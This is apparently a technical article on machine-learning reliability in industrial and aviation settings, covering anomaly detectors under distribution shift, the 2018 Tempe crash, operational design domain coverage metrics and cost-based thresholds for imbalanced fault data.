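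Now suppose the lamp causes glare on smooth metal, which adds 3 to the scores of ordinary patches but only 0.5 to the score of a patch with a dark crack. Ordinary patches now score 4 and the cracked one 3.5. The highest-scoring patch on a cracked part is therefore an ordinary one, so cracked and sound parts both score 4 and no threshold can separate them. The AUROC falls to about 50%.

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, report that this uneven rise makes PatchCore unreliable when conditions change. Muhamath (2026), in *ShiftSplit-AD*, measured the effect on a threshold using photographs of bottles and a detector that compares patches in a similar way. A threshold that flagged 5% of the sound bottles in clean photographs flagged all of them after random noise was added to the images. The test covered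 only one product and one artificial change, but it shows that a detector can become useless even when the bottles stay the same.

Muhamath also tried to remove the effect without using photographs from the new conditions. The method separates broad deviations in each image, which a change of lighting might produce, from a few isolated patches, which a defect might produce, and scores only the patches. This raised the AUROC from 67.8% to 72.9% on photographs of aircraft engine blades taken in changed conditions, but lowered the average AUROC from 98.9% to 91.3% on clean photographs of four products. The AUROC also fell from 88.9% to 78.0% for one of the four kinds of blade damage, labelled "breakdown" in the data set. The shape of a deviation is an unreliable guide to its cause because real defects can be broad and glare can be local.

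### The Valeo and Intel experiment

In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) measured the loss for eight anomaly detectors. The researchers work for the car-parts supplier Valeo and for Intel. They trained each detector on normal images of twelve products from three data sets, two of which contain real production defects, then tested it on the original test images and on altered copies.

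The alterations imitated changes in camera motion and quality (blur and noise), lighting (shadows and changes of up to 50% in brightness, contrast and colour saturation) and camera position (rotation by up to 5 degrees, cropping and a change of perspective). A program chose one or two of these three kinds at random for each image, and the researchers averaged the results over three runs.

They used another data set, AeBAD, to test real changes. It contains photographs of aero-engine blades taken with varied backgrounds, lighting and camera angles. The table gives the AUROC, as a percentage, for all eight detectors.

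| Detector | Twelve products, original images | Twelve products, altered images | AeBAD, same conditions | AeBAD, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| RD4AD | 90.7 | 48.6 | 80.7 | 77.0 |
| MMR | 91.2 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 81.8 |
| CSFlow | 87.9 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 56.3 |
| MSFlow | 87.9 | 53.6 | 62.2 | 50.7 |
| SimpleNet | 80.7 | 56.5 | 60.4 | 52.1 |
| DRAEM | 77.6 | 52.4 | 59.6 | 54.8 |
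| GLASS | 86.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 |

On the altered images, PatchCore lost 17 points and RD4AD lost 42, which left RD4AD no better than guessing. The two detectors had scored almost the same on the original images, so those scores did not show how much more RD4AD would lose. RD4AD compares a fixed network with a second one trained to reproduce its features on normal images, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of a defect.

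Baitieva and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from which features the detectors use. The early layers of an image network respond to fine detail such as edges and texture. PatchCore skips the first layer, while RD4AD and MSFlow include it. That would fit a loss caused partly by noise and blur, but the researchers did not test it separately. More generally, they attribute the losses to the fact that these detectors are designed to react to very small departures from the training images.

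They also calculated the share of sound parts that the system can clear without human inspection while missing no more than 2% of defective ones, which matters more to a factory. On the altered images, this share fell from 40.9% to 14.2% for PatchCore and from 44.7% to 2.0% for RD4AD. In a run of 9,900 sound parts, RD4AD would clear about 4,400 before the change and about 200 after it. These figures are optimistic because they use the best threshold for the altered images, and finding that threshold requires known defects photographed in the new conditions.

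The losses on real blades were smaller, from 1.6 points for PatchCore to 17.1 for GLASS. Some of the difference comes from the design of the tests. In the simulation every image was altered differently, so a heavily altered sound part could easily get a higher anomaly score than a lightly altered defective one. When a factory changes its lamps, the images of all the parts change together. Random cropping may also have removed some defects near the edge of the picture, which no detector could then have found.

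However, several detectors already scored little better than guessing on the blades, so their scores could not drop much further. SimpleNet started at 60.4, about ten points above guessing, and dropped eight points. A small drop on AeBAD is therefore reassuring only for detectors with a good starting score, such as MMR, which comes from the same paper as the data set.

### Comparing scores across benchmarks

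Researchers often illustrate how changed conditions hurt a detector's performance by comparing its scores on an easy data set and a hard one. The easy one is usually MVTec AD, published in 2019, which covers 15 kinds of products and materials with deliberately made defects. In *SPARC*, Han, Chu and colleagues (2026) quote scores for PatchCore of 99.1% on MVTec AD and 71.0% on a blade data set. They warn that such gaps mix the change in conditions with differences in products, defects, image shape and the general difficulty of the task.

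The Valeo and Intel results show how large that mixture can be. PatchCore scored 71.9% on the blades when conditions stayed the same and 70.3% when they changed, so nearly all of the 28-point gap between the two data sets was present without any change in conditions. The 70.3% is an average over three kinds of change and could hide a larger loss for one of them. Han and colleagues note that comparisons within the blade data show substantial losses from a changed viewpoint.

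MVTec AD 2, a harder successor to MVTec AD, contains photographs of eight products, including cans, rice, walnuts and fabric, each taken in at least four kinds of lighting. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) tested INP-Former, a newer detector. It summarises the normal-looking content of each new photograph in a few sets of features, called prototypes, and rebuilds the photograph's features from them. It treats whatever it rebuilds badly as a possible defect. Its AUROC was 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on MVTec AD 2.

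Liang and Osorio Rivera then separated the photographs by lighting and compared each condition with regular lighting for the same products. They did this for two versions of the detector, one with a single prototype and one with the default six.

| Lighting | Products | Change in AUROC, one prototype | Change in AUROC, six prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | 8 | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| Underexposed | 8 | −2.6 | −4.0 |
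| Shift 1 | 8 | −5.1 | −1.7 |
| Shift 2 | 7 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Shift 3 | 7 | −6.7 | −2.5 |
| Shift 4 | 1 | +6.7 | +12.0 |

Where changed lighting lowered scores, the drop was between 0.2 and 6.7 points. In regular lighting, the six-prototype version scored only 68.2%, already 31 points below its result on the older set, so most of the 36-point gap reflects harder products and defects. INP-Former takes its prototypes from the photograph being inspected, so they change along with the lighting, which may also have limited the drop.

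These figures are rough. Each product had 15 defective and only 4 to 12 normal photographs per condition, and the researchers trained each version once. With 15 defective and 4 normal photographs, there are 60 pairs to rank, so reversing one pair moves the AUROC by 1.7 points. The 12-point gain in the last row comes from one product and is more likely due to chance than to better lighting. The names "shift 1" to "shift 4" can mean different lamps for different products.

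AUROC also understates the loss in performance. In the first shifted condition, the six-prototype version lost only 1.7 points of AUROC but 9.3 points of AU-PRO, which measures how well the detector marks the defective area. That matters if a robot or an inspector uses the marked area to decide what to do with the part.

The loss can be much larger when the missing condition is the product itself. Liang and Osorio Rivera took a version of INP-Former that its developers had trained on Real-IAD, a collection of 30 other kinds of objects, and tested it unchanged on two data sets. It scored 69.2% on MVTec AD and 51.5% on VisA, a set of 12 products. The same design scored 99.7% and 98.9% after training on those products. This comparison is fair because the test images are the same and only the training differs.

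### A few images from the new conditions

If the problem is a lack of examples, even a few should help. Liang and Osorio Rivera continued training the unsuitable version on normal images of the new products, adjusting only about 5% of its parameters. Its AUROC rose from 69.2% to 98.2% on MVTec AD and from 51.5% to 94.4% on VisA.

SPARC, a method from Han and colleagues, uses two to eight images that an inspector has checked and found normal. It works on the patch features of an existing detector and needs no further training. At each position in the image, it finds the directions in which the checked images' features differ, then removes variation in those directions from the stored features and from those of every new image. With eight checked images there are at most seven such directions, out of hundreds in the features, so most of the information about a defect should remain.

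With eight images, PatchCore's AUROC rose from 68.7% to 83.6% on MVTec AD 2, but only from 64.1% to 66.3% on the blades. Across seven detectors, the average gain on the two sets was 13.8 points. On two data sets without deliberate changes in conditions, the effects were small and mixed.

The gain on MVTec AD 2 is larger than any loss from lighting in the INP-Former experiment, which is odd if SPARC corrects only changes in imaging. A likely reason is that SPARC also removes ordinary differences between normal parts, which Han and colleagues acknowledge its calculation cannot distinguish from variation due to new conditions. Removing these differences may help because walnuts and grains of rice vary a great deal. The method also depends on someone noticing the change and collecting the images before the system goes back to work.

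### A better image that hid defects

New lighting and noise tend to raise anomaly scores. A change in conditions can also lower them, and then the detector misses defects.

Kauffmann and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple detector, D2Neighbors, which compares a photograph with the normal ones pixel by pixel. It adds up the squared differences and bases the score on the closest matches. They used five products from MVTec AD on which the detector worked well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.92.

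They then calculated how much each pixel and each level of detail contributed to the scores. Much of the score came from the defects, as it should. But a considerable part came from the background, mostly from its finest level of detail, the pixel-to-pixel variation that has nothing to do with the product.

Some of that detail came from shrinking the original photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. The software used nearest-neighbour resizing, a fast method that keeps one original pixel for each new one and discards the rest, which leaves rough edges and noise. Kauffmann and colleagues replaced it with a better method that averages neighbouring pixels, then tested the same detector again. The detector missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%, and its F1 score fell to 0.80.

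A simplified calculation explains why better images led to worse results. Suppose noise adds 10 to every score and a defect adds another 4, so sound products score 10 and defective ones 14, with the threshold at 12. If smoother resizing cuts the noise to 4, sound products score 4 and defective ones 8. The gap is still 4, but both scores are now below the threshold, so the detector misses the defects. The threshold had depended on noise from a setting in the image software.

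PatchCore, which doesn't compare raw pixels, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Once they knew what the detectors relied on, Kauffmann and colleagues could largely prevent the loss by slightly blurring every photograph the detectors received, in both training and use. With the blur, D2Neighbors scored 0.94 with the old resizing and 0.93 with the new, and PatchCore scored 0.97 and 0.96.

Kauffmann and colleagues blame the detectors' design more than the data, because comparing pixels does not filter out noise. Their explanation is fair, but the noise could become a problem only because every training image had gone through the same resizing step. The experiment simulated the change on public images of five products, so 26% is not an estimate for factories in general. However, replacing an image library is a routine software update, and few engineers would think to list the resizing method in an operational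 design domain (ODD).

### The Tempe crash

Laboratory tests can change one condition at a time, but accidents usually have several causes. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

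According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", but never as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path partly from its class, with vehicles and bicycles following their lane and "other" objects staying still. Each time her class changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her steady movement across the road.

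The software did not place the pedestrian in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, a precaution Uber had introduced to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. After that second, the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision. In such cases the design called for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

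The car was operating within the limits Uber had set for its tests in the area: speeds up to 45 mph, no highways, no heavy rain or snow, and any lighting. Those limits did not exclude roads where people cross away from a crosswalk, yet the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block.

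The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, because she had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. It attributed the software's failure to predict the woman's path to three problems. The software did not identify her as a pedestrian, it ignored the earlier positions of reclassified objects, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of jaywalking. The last two were design decisions that more training data would not have changed.

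Training data could have contributed to the wrong classification. A classifier with few examples of people pushing bicycles across open road might well switch between "bicycle" and "vehicle". But the NTSB makes no finding about training data in its analysis of pedestrian detection. It says that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system, and faults Uber for not adding safeguards against foreseeable errors. The crash is therefore good evidence that a system can fail fatally in a situation its developers knew about and did not provide for, but it is not evidence that a biased data set caused the failure.

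Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the company's account in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the newer version classified the woman correctly at a distance of about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before that moment. The sensors had evidently recorded enough to recognise her. However, the new version contained other changes besides the redesigned rules for prediction and braking, so the test can't show whether new rules or a retrained classifier corrected the classification.

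## Can a data set be shown to cover the operating domain?

A data set is complete if it has examples from every part of the operational design domain (ODD), and representative if its examples occur in the same proportions as in use. It can have either property without the other. Engineers can check completeness if they can list the conditions that matter and divide them into a manageable number of cases. Representativeness is harder to check because they have to know how often each condition will occur.

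### Completeness and representativeness

Suppose the foundry casts 70% of its parts in aluminium, 29.99% in bronze and 0.01%, or one part in 10,000, in magnesium. Its engineers could assemble either of these sets of photographs:

| Alloy | Share of parts in use | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 70% | 7,000 | 3,400 |
| Bronze | 29.99% | 3,000 | 3,300 |
| Magnesium | 0.01% | 0 | 3,300 |

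Set A matches the proportions of alloys in use to within a hundredth of a percentage point, but it is incomplete because it contains no magnesium parts. Set B covers all three alloys, but in badly wrong proportions. A random sample of 10,000 parts would miss magnesium about 37% of the time, while a random sample of a million would almost never miss it. Matching the proportions therefore conflicts with covering every condition mainly when a condition is rare relative to the size of the set.

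Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) describe a real data set of the second kind in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. They work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) on experimental neural networks that advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. Their data came from earlier simulations. One parameter was the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, which ranged from −2,800 to 2,800 feet. They divided this range into 100 intervals and found data in about 90% of them. But most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while their target distribution spread across the whole range. The data failed their main test of representativeness, although it was nearly complete for this parameter.

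### Random, stratified and expert sampling

How engineers choose examples affects which property the data set has. In simple random sampling, every case in the population has the same chance of selection. If the foundry photographs parts at random all year, each alloy and season appears in roughly the right proportion, and the engineers can calculate the likely error. For a condition with a true share p, the share in a sample of n varies by about √(p(1−p)/n). With 10,000 photographs, this variation is less than half a percentage point for bronze. For magnesium it is as large as the share itself, so the sample gives almost no information about how common magnesium is.

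Stratified sampling divides the population into non-overlapping groups, such as alloys, and draws at random within each. The foundry could draw exactly 7,000 aluminium and 3,000 bronze parts, which removes chance variation in their proportions. It could also sample more magnesium parts than their share of the population and correct the proportions later with weights.

In expert sampling, an experienced inspector uses judgement to choose parts, and might pick typical ones or unusual ones that a random draw would take years to find. Delseny and colleagues consider this as valid as random sampling for studying a specific phenomenon, but it can favour anomalies at the expense of representativeness. There is also no formula for how unrepresentative an inspector's selection may be.

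Whichever method they use, engineers have to decide when to stop collecting data. Delseny and colleagues point to a technique from ecology, the rarefaction curve, which plots the number of species found against the sampling effort. Ecologists keep sampling until the curve levels off. The foundry could do the same with kinds of surface defect, but if the curve levels off in January, the foundry could still be missing a defect that appears only in August heat.

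A random sample carries a statistical guarantee even when nobody knows the population's distribution beforehand, which is why opinion polls work. Delseny and colleagues conclude that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative if the distribution is unknown, which is too strong if taken literally. But the guarantee applies only to the population that the engineers sampled, and they need one for the population the system will meet. The foundry can sample this year's castings at random, but it has no access to next year's. Engineers can therefore find faults in a sampling plan but can't prove that it is good.

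### Comparing data with a target

If someone states how often each condition should occur, engineers can measure how far the data departs from that target. Stefani and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a sum over all bins:

D = Σ p_target · ln(p_target / p_data).

It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows quickly where the target expects examples and the data has few. If half the foundry's parts are aluminium and half bronze, but 90% of the photographs show aluminium, then

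D = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

The DLR team counts 0.5 or more as a failure, a limit of its own because EASA sets none. The altitude data scored 1.04.

The team also tried the chi-squared test, a standard way to check whether data fits a distribution, and found it unsuitable. The test statistic is

χ² = n · Σ (p_data − p_target)² / p_target,

so it grows with the number of examples n. With 10,000 photographs, a split of 51% to 49% where the target is 50 to 50 gives a χ² of 4. The usual limit for two bins is 3.84, so the test rejects a set that most engineers would accept. Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million rows of data, and the test rejected even a parameter whose values were spread almost perfectly evenly, as intended.

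To remove the effect of sample size, they also calculated Cramér's V, which they define as √(χ²/n). The altitude data scored 0.17, and they rate this "good". The rating is doubtful because the published values don't fit the formula. The evenly spread parameter has a V of 0.0013, which for 1.97 million rows implies a χ² of only about 3. With 100 bins the limit is above 120, so the data would easily have passed the test. The published values probably include some further scaling, and the divergence is the safer measure.

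Both measures depend on the target. Stefani and colleagues recommend deriving it from, in order of preference, operational records, reference simulations, physical assumptions, and expert knowledge or existing standards. They say engineers should mark the parameter as undefined if none of these is available. In their demonstration, they relied on expert knowledge and assumed a broad bell curve for altitude. They concede that the failure partly reflects this choice, because the aircraft in realistic encounters are mostly at similar altitudes. The same data might pass against a different target, so a poor score can result from a problem with either the data or the assumed target.

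### Counting combinations of conditions

Completeness doesn't depend on how often conditions occur, so engineers can measure it by counting. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) set out a method for this in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, partly to meet EASA's demand for evidence of completeness. They applied it to VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend.

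They first divided each parameter into bins.

| Parameter | Range | Bins at first | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude relative to the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine options | 9 | 1 |

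Multiplying the bin counts in the first column gives 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers then reduced two parameters to a single bin each, because their simulations always kept the other aircraft level and because the previous advice serves to stop the system from changing its advice every second, not to describe the positions of the aircraft. That left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations.

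Next they removed combinations that could not lead to a collision or that they considered harmless. A near collision means passing within 100 feet vertically. If the other aircraft stays level, the gap can close by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. With τ seconds left, only altitude differences up to

h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 · τ)

can still become dangerous. At 10 seconds the limit is about 633 feet, so an aircraft 1,000 feet above no longer matters. From about 26 seconds upwards, the whole range matters.

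The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart, for example when the pilot's own aircraft is below the other one and descending. This excludes about half of the combinations, and the altitude rule excludes about a fifth of the rest, leaving 76,416.

Coverage is then the share of the remaining combinations that contain at least one example:

coverage = covered combinations / remaining combinations.

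The method requires a coverage of 1. The existing simulation data covered 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. Before the two rules were applied, the data had covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%. The rules therefore discarded more than two thirds of the combinations that the data had covered.

The team had not designed the old simulations for coverage, so a low figure is unsurprising. Still, 1.97 million rows filled only a few thousand combinations, which shows that the size of a data set is a poor guide to its coverage. Checking one parameter at a time would have hidden the problem. In the other DLR paper, which used somewhat different ranges, data from the team's earlier simulations filled about 90% of the altitude bins, 64% of the bins for the aircraft's own vertical speed and all the time bins. The count also produces a list of the 74,415 missing combinations, which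 engineers can turn into new simulations.

Stefani and colleagues argue that the reduction discards no combination relevant to safety. This is convincing for the altitude rule as long as the other aircraft stays level, because the rule assumes the fastest possible approach. The argument is weaker for the rule about aircraft moving apart, because whether such a situation is harmless depends on what the system does. If a pilot is 200 feet below another aircraft and descending, wrong advice to climb creates the danger the network was meant to prevent. A test set without such situations would not reveal this mistake.

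The largest reduction also differs from the others because the researchers merged combinations by simplifying the problem rather than by proving them irrelevant. Each of the resulting 192,000 combinations stands for 288 of the original ones. A climbing intruder lies within the original ranges, but full coverage of the 76,416 combinations would not show that the data set covers this case.

### Why the count explodes

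If k parameters have b bins each, there are b to the power of k combinations. With ten bins per parameter, four parameters give 10,000 combinations and twelve give a trillion. Adding one ten-bin parameter to the VerticalCAS study would raise its 76,416 combinations to 764,160. Halving the bin widths of the study's three remaining parameters would instead multiply the count by eight. Wider bins keep the count manageable, but a bin that counts as covered can then contain a dangerous gap.

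Stefani and colleagues suggest merging related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain. Engineers could also leave out very unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees, or require only that every pair of conditions occurs somewhere in the data. Ten parameters with ten bins each have 10 billion full combinations but only 4,500 pairs. However, if a detector fails only on bronze parts in low sunlight with a dusty lens, a test set could cover every pair and still contain no example of that failure.

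### One example in a bin

A combination counts as covered once the data set contains one example of it. In a test set, coverage shows only that someone tried the model on that combination. Stefani and colleagues compare this with the principle in conventional software testing that running a faulty line of code exposes the fault only if the line corrupts the program's state and the corruption reaches the output.

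If a model gives wrong advice in 1% of the situations within one bin, a single random test will miss the problem 99 times out of 100. To be 95% confident that the error rate in the bin is below 1%, engineers would need 299 random tests without an error. Doing this for all 76,416 combinations would take almost 23 million tests.

In a training set, one example is also weak evidence because a single photograph among 10,000 hardly affects the average loss. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

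### Conditions that nobody named

A coverage figure does not account for conditions missing from the ODD. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, tested a network that marks railway tracks in pictures taken from trains and trams. They checked pairs of labels, such as a type of weather and an object in the scene, and found 712 of the 714 possible pairs, or 99.7%. But the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so this figure did not account for fog.

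Adding artificial fog to all the test images lowered the network's score from 57.68% to 43.87%. The score measures the overlap between the areas the network marks and the true ones. Artificial fog may differ from real fog, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the near-perfect coverage figure gave no indication of it. Artificial sensor noise, which is unlikely to appear on a list of weather conditions, reduced the score to below 5%.

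Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that a longer list, for example one that adds fog and noise, doesn't solve the problem, because a network may not divide its inputs into the categories that people use, such as roads, weather and signs. In their example, a widely used detector classified a picture of street art on a building as a bus. No reasonable list of driving conditions would have included such a picture. They warn that relying on human categories creates false confidence, and they propose examining the trained model to find out where it works.

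They also cite the Tempe crash as a consequence of this mismatch, a claim that goes further than the NTSB's findings. Their work is a short position paper without experiments, and they say they are unsure how feasible their proposal is.

Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that inputs close together in the ODD can lie far apart inside the network, and vice versa. They argue that the two kinds of coverage complement each other, since an applicant still has to justify the system's operating conditions in terms that people understand. This argument is good for VerticalCAS, whose inputs are the same few quantities that the engineers divided into bins. It is much weaker for a camera, because fog, glare and dirt reach the network only as changes in pixels.

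### Images have no agreed parameters

Before engineers can divide images into bins, they have to decide what to measure. Delseny and colleagues explain that comparing distributions requires a space in which distances are meaningful, which raw pixels don't provide. Two photographs of the same crack under different lamps can differ in nearly every pixel, while a cracked part and a sound one under the same lamp may differ in only a few.

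Some tasks are narrow enough to avoid this problem. Delseny and colleagues cite a project on the early detection of breast cancer that used nearly 90,000 mammograms. All the images showed the same part of the body, and the hospitals took them under a strict procedure, so most of the variation came from factors such as age, genetics and body size. Researchers can group patients by such factors and sample within each group. The foundry's task is similarly narrow, because the camera is fixed and the range of parts is limited. Delseny and colleagues consider this kind of sampling futile for recognising objects in video of open surroundings, unless engineers severely restrict the ODD.

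Another option is to generate the images. For the LARD runway images, each aircraft position was chosen before rendering, so how evenly the positions filled the approach cone could be measured. This works for position and angle, but it doesn't measure whether the textures and colours match those from a real camera.

Delseny and colleagues consider it impossible to guarantee in advance that a set of images is representative, but possible to detect some cases where it is not. If images collected during operation differ clearly from the training images, the training set was not representative.

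### EASA's tests of the available tools

EASA commissioned a two-year project from the MLEAP Consortium (Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis) to find out what existing methods can do. The consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reviews more than 80 sources and tests a selection of tools on aviation tasks.

The clearest results came from well-described data. The consortium had recordings of air traffic radio labelled with each speaker's role, sex and accent. Using a method that searches for rare combinations of these attributes, it found too few recordings of women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents. It also compared the recordings with published employment figures. Women spoke in 5.6% of the pilots' recordings, close to their share of about 5% among pilots worldwide. They spoke in 49.5% of the controllers' recordings,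 against a reference figure of about 20%. There was no reference figure for accents, so the consortium could not judge whether the mix was right.

Another test showed how strongly the result depends on the choice of categories. The consortium divided 94 million entries from a collision-avoidance table into four risk levels by the distance between the aircraft. About 95% fell into the "safe" level, which began at only 2,000 feet, and none into the "average risk" level. The consortium blamed its own categories rather than the table, and concluded that domain experts have to define the categories before anyone looks at the data.

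The results for images were less definite. One method compressed each photograph of aircraft damage into two numbers and plotted them as a point. The consortium then added altered copies of the photographs. The plot for lightning strikes became fuller, which suggested better completeness, while the pattern for dents changed shape, which suggested worse representativeness. But the altered images of lightning strikes were made from only a few dozen originals and showed no new strikes, so the fuller plot is weak evidence of better coverage.

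Ryan and McDermid recommend methods that examine the trained network, but these did little better. One recorded which parts of the network responded to the test images and gave weak evidence that the training, validation and test sets resembled one another. Another measured how the network grouped the images, but its results were inconclusive, partly because it was designed for simpler classification tasks.

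None of the tools measured completeness or representativeness directly. The consortium recommends combining several of them, before and after training, and having experts interpret the results. Like Delseny and colleagues, it identifies an obstacle to objective estimates, which require knowing the full extent and distribution of what the system will encounter. It adds that completeness and representativeness conflict, because developers have to over-represent rare cases for a model to learn them.

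### Which data sets must be representative?

Because representativeness is hard to establish, the working group behind the 2021 white paper asked whether every data set needs it. One proposal was to require it only of the test set, which is used to show that the system performs well enough. Delseny and colleagues describe this idea as still very controversial within the group. Opponents argued that developers might discover a weak training set only at the final test, when correcting it costs most, and that the change would remove one level of verification and so increase the risk.

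*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) argues that training and test data have different roles, and that developers of safety-critical systems should specify the test distribution based on the operating environment. The *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) requires data to represent each operational situation "sufficiently", and asks for situations to appear in their expected proportions when engineers evaluate operational performance. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows unusual events to be more common in both training and test data than in reality, if developers justify the trade-off and assess its effect on safety.

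The argument for the proposal is stronger, provided that the training set must still be complete. Checking for missing conditions would catch many weak training sets early, which answers much of the objection about cost. It would also let developers add rare cases on purpose. A requirement for realistic proportions in training would prevent this, although proportions affect the model less than having enough examples of each condition.

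Even a test set doesn't need realistic proportions if engineers know the true ones. They can measure the error rate for each condition and combine the results:

overall error = Σ (share in use × error rate).

Suppose the foundry's detector is wrong on 1% of aluminium parts, 2% of bronze parts and 30% of magnesium parts. Set B has thousands of photographs of each alloy, enough to measure all three error rates, and weighting them by each alloy's share in use gives an overall error of 1.3%. Set A, the representative one, would also give about 1.3%, but would not show that the detector is wrong on 30% of magnesium parts.

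## Why do models trained on few faults miss faults?

A model trained on 9,900 sound castings and 100 cracked ones can miss cracks for three reasons. Cracks are so rare that even a suspicious casting is probably sound, so a model that minimises errors classifies it as sound. The 100 cracked castings can't include every kind of crack. The sound castings can also dominate training. Engineers often call all three problems "class imbalance", but lowering the decision threshold helps only with the first, and adding photographs of sound castings helps with none of them.

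### Rarity and the decision threshold

Suppose a faint line appears 20 times as often in photographs of cracked castings as in photographs of sound ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a casting with such a line is cracked. If 1% of castings are cracked, the odds before looking at the photograph are 1 to 99, and the line multiplies them by 20:

(1/99) × 20 ≈ 0.20, which is a chance of 0.20/1.20 ≈ 17%.

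A model that minimises the number of errors passes this casting, because rejecting it would be wrong 83% of the time. The line would have to be 99 times as common on cracked castings as on sound ones to raise the chance of a crack to 50%. The model's score of 0.17 is accurate, but the model misses cracked castings like this one because the threshold for rejection is 50%. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) gives the same explanation for why classifiers trained on very unbalanced data rarely predict the rare class.

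The threshold should depend on what each mistake costs. Let p be the chance of a crack, M the cost of a missed crack and F the cost of a false alarm. Passing the casting costs p·M on average and rejecting it costs (1 − p)·F, so rejecting is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If a missed crack costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the foundry should reject any casting whose chance of being cracked is above 1/101, or about 0.99%. That includes the casting with the faint line, and even a casting whose photograph gives no information, since its chance of being cracked is 1%. This makes sense only if "reject" means sending the part to a cheap second inspection.

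Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, compare two factory layouts that need different thresholds. In one, the factory scraps flagged parts and inspects the rest again, so false alarms waste good parts, while a later check can catch misses. In the other, parts that pass leave the factory, so misses matter more. *Dealing with Class Imbalance using Thresholding* (2016), on scrap detection, warns that common remedies for class imbalance often overcompensate, because a false alarm may set off expensive follow-up work.

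### The Scania trucks

The truck maker Scania published a data set on failures of the air pressure system that its heavy trucks use for braking and changing gear. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, Scania set a cost of 10 for an unnecessary workshop check and 500 for missing a faulty truck. At these costs, checking a truck is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds 10/510, or about 2%.

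The training set has 1,000 records of air-pressure failures and 59,000 other records. With a 50% probability threshold, a well-trained classifier flags a truck only if its readings are at least 59 times as common among the air-pressure failures as among the other records. Lowering the threshold to 2% reduces the required ratio to 1.2.

The test set has 15,625 negative and 375 positive records, according to *A Cost-Sensitive Transformer Model for Prognostics Under Highly Imbalanced Industrial Data* (2024). A model that never flags a truck is right in 97.7% of these cases but costs 187,500, which is more than the 156,250 it would cost to send every truck to the workshop.

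The formula works only if the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, and often they are not. *THORS* (2018) instead trained a classifier on 24,000 of the Scania records and used another 24,000 to search for the threshold with the lowest cost.

A second requirement is that faults are as common in use as in the data. That is doubtful here because *Evaluating the Role of Data Enrichment Approaches Towards Rare Event Analysis* (2024) describes the negative records as failures unrelated to the air pressure system and says experts selected the records. If only one truck in 500 on the road had an air pressure system failure, a record that scored 2% would have about a 0.24% chance of being a fault, and checking the truck wouldn't be worth the cost.

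Scania has since published data on another, unnamed truck part. The *SCANIA Component X Dataset* (2024) has five classes and a cost for each type of misclassification. Overstating the danger costs 7 to 10, and understating it costs 200 to 500.

### Imbalance in other industrial data sets

Faults are scarce in factory data partly because earlier checks remove defective parts before they reach the end of the production line. Wheat and colleagues point out that this makes end-of-line testing one of the hardest places to collect defects. Some quality tests also destroy the product, which limits how many parts manufacturers can label.

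The table below includes two data sets from the German manufacturer Bosch, as listed by Wheat and colleagues, and height measurements of carbon-fibre tape from *A Comparative Study of Open Source Computer Vision Models* (2024).

| Data set | Examples | Faulty share | Faulty examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch production line | 1,183,747 | 0.6% | about 7,100 |
| Scania air pressure system (training set) | 60,000 | 1.7% | 1,000 |
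| Bosch machining | 851 | 4% | about 34 |
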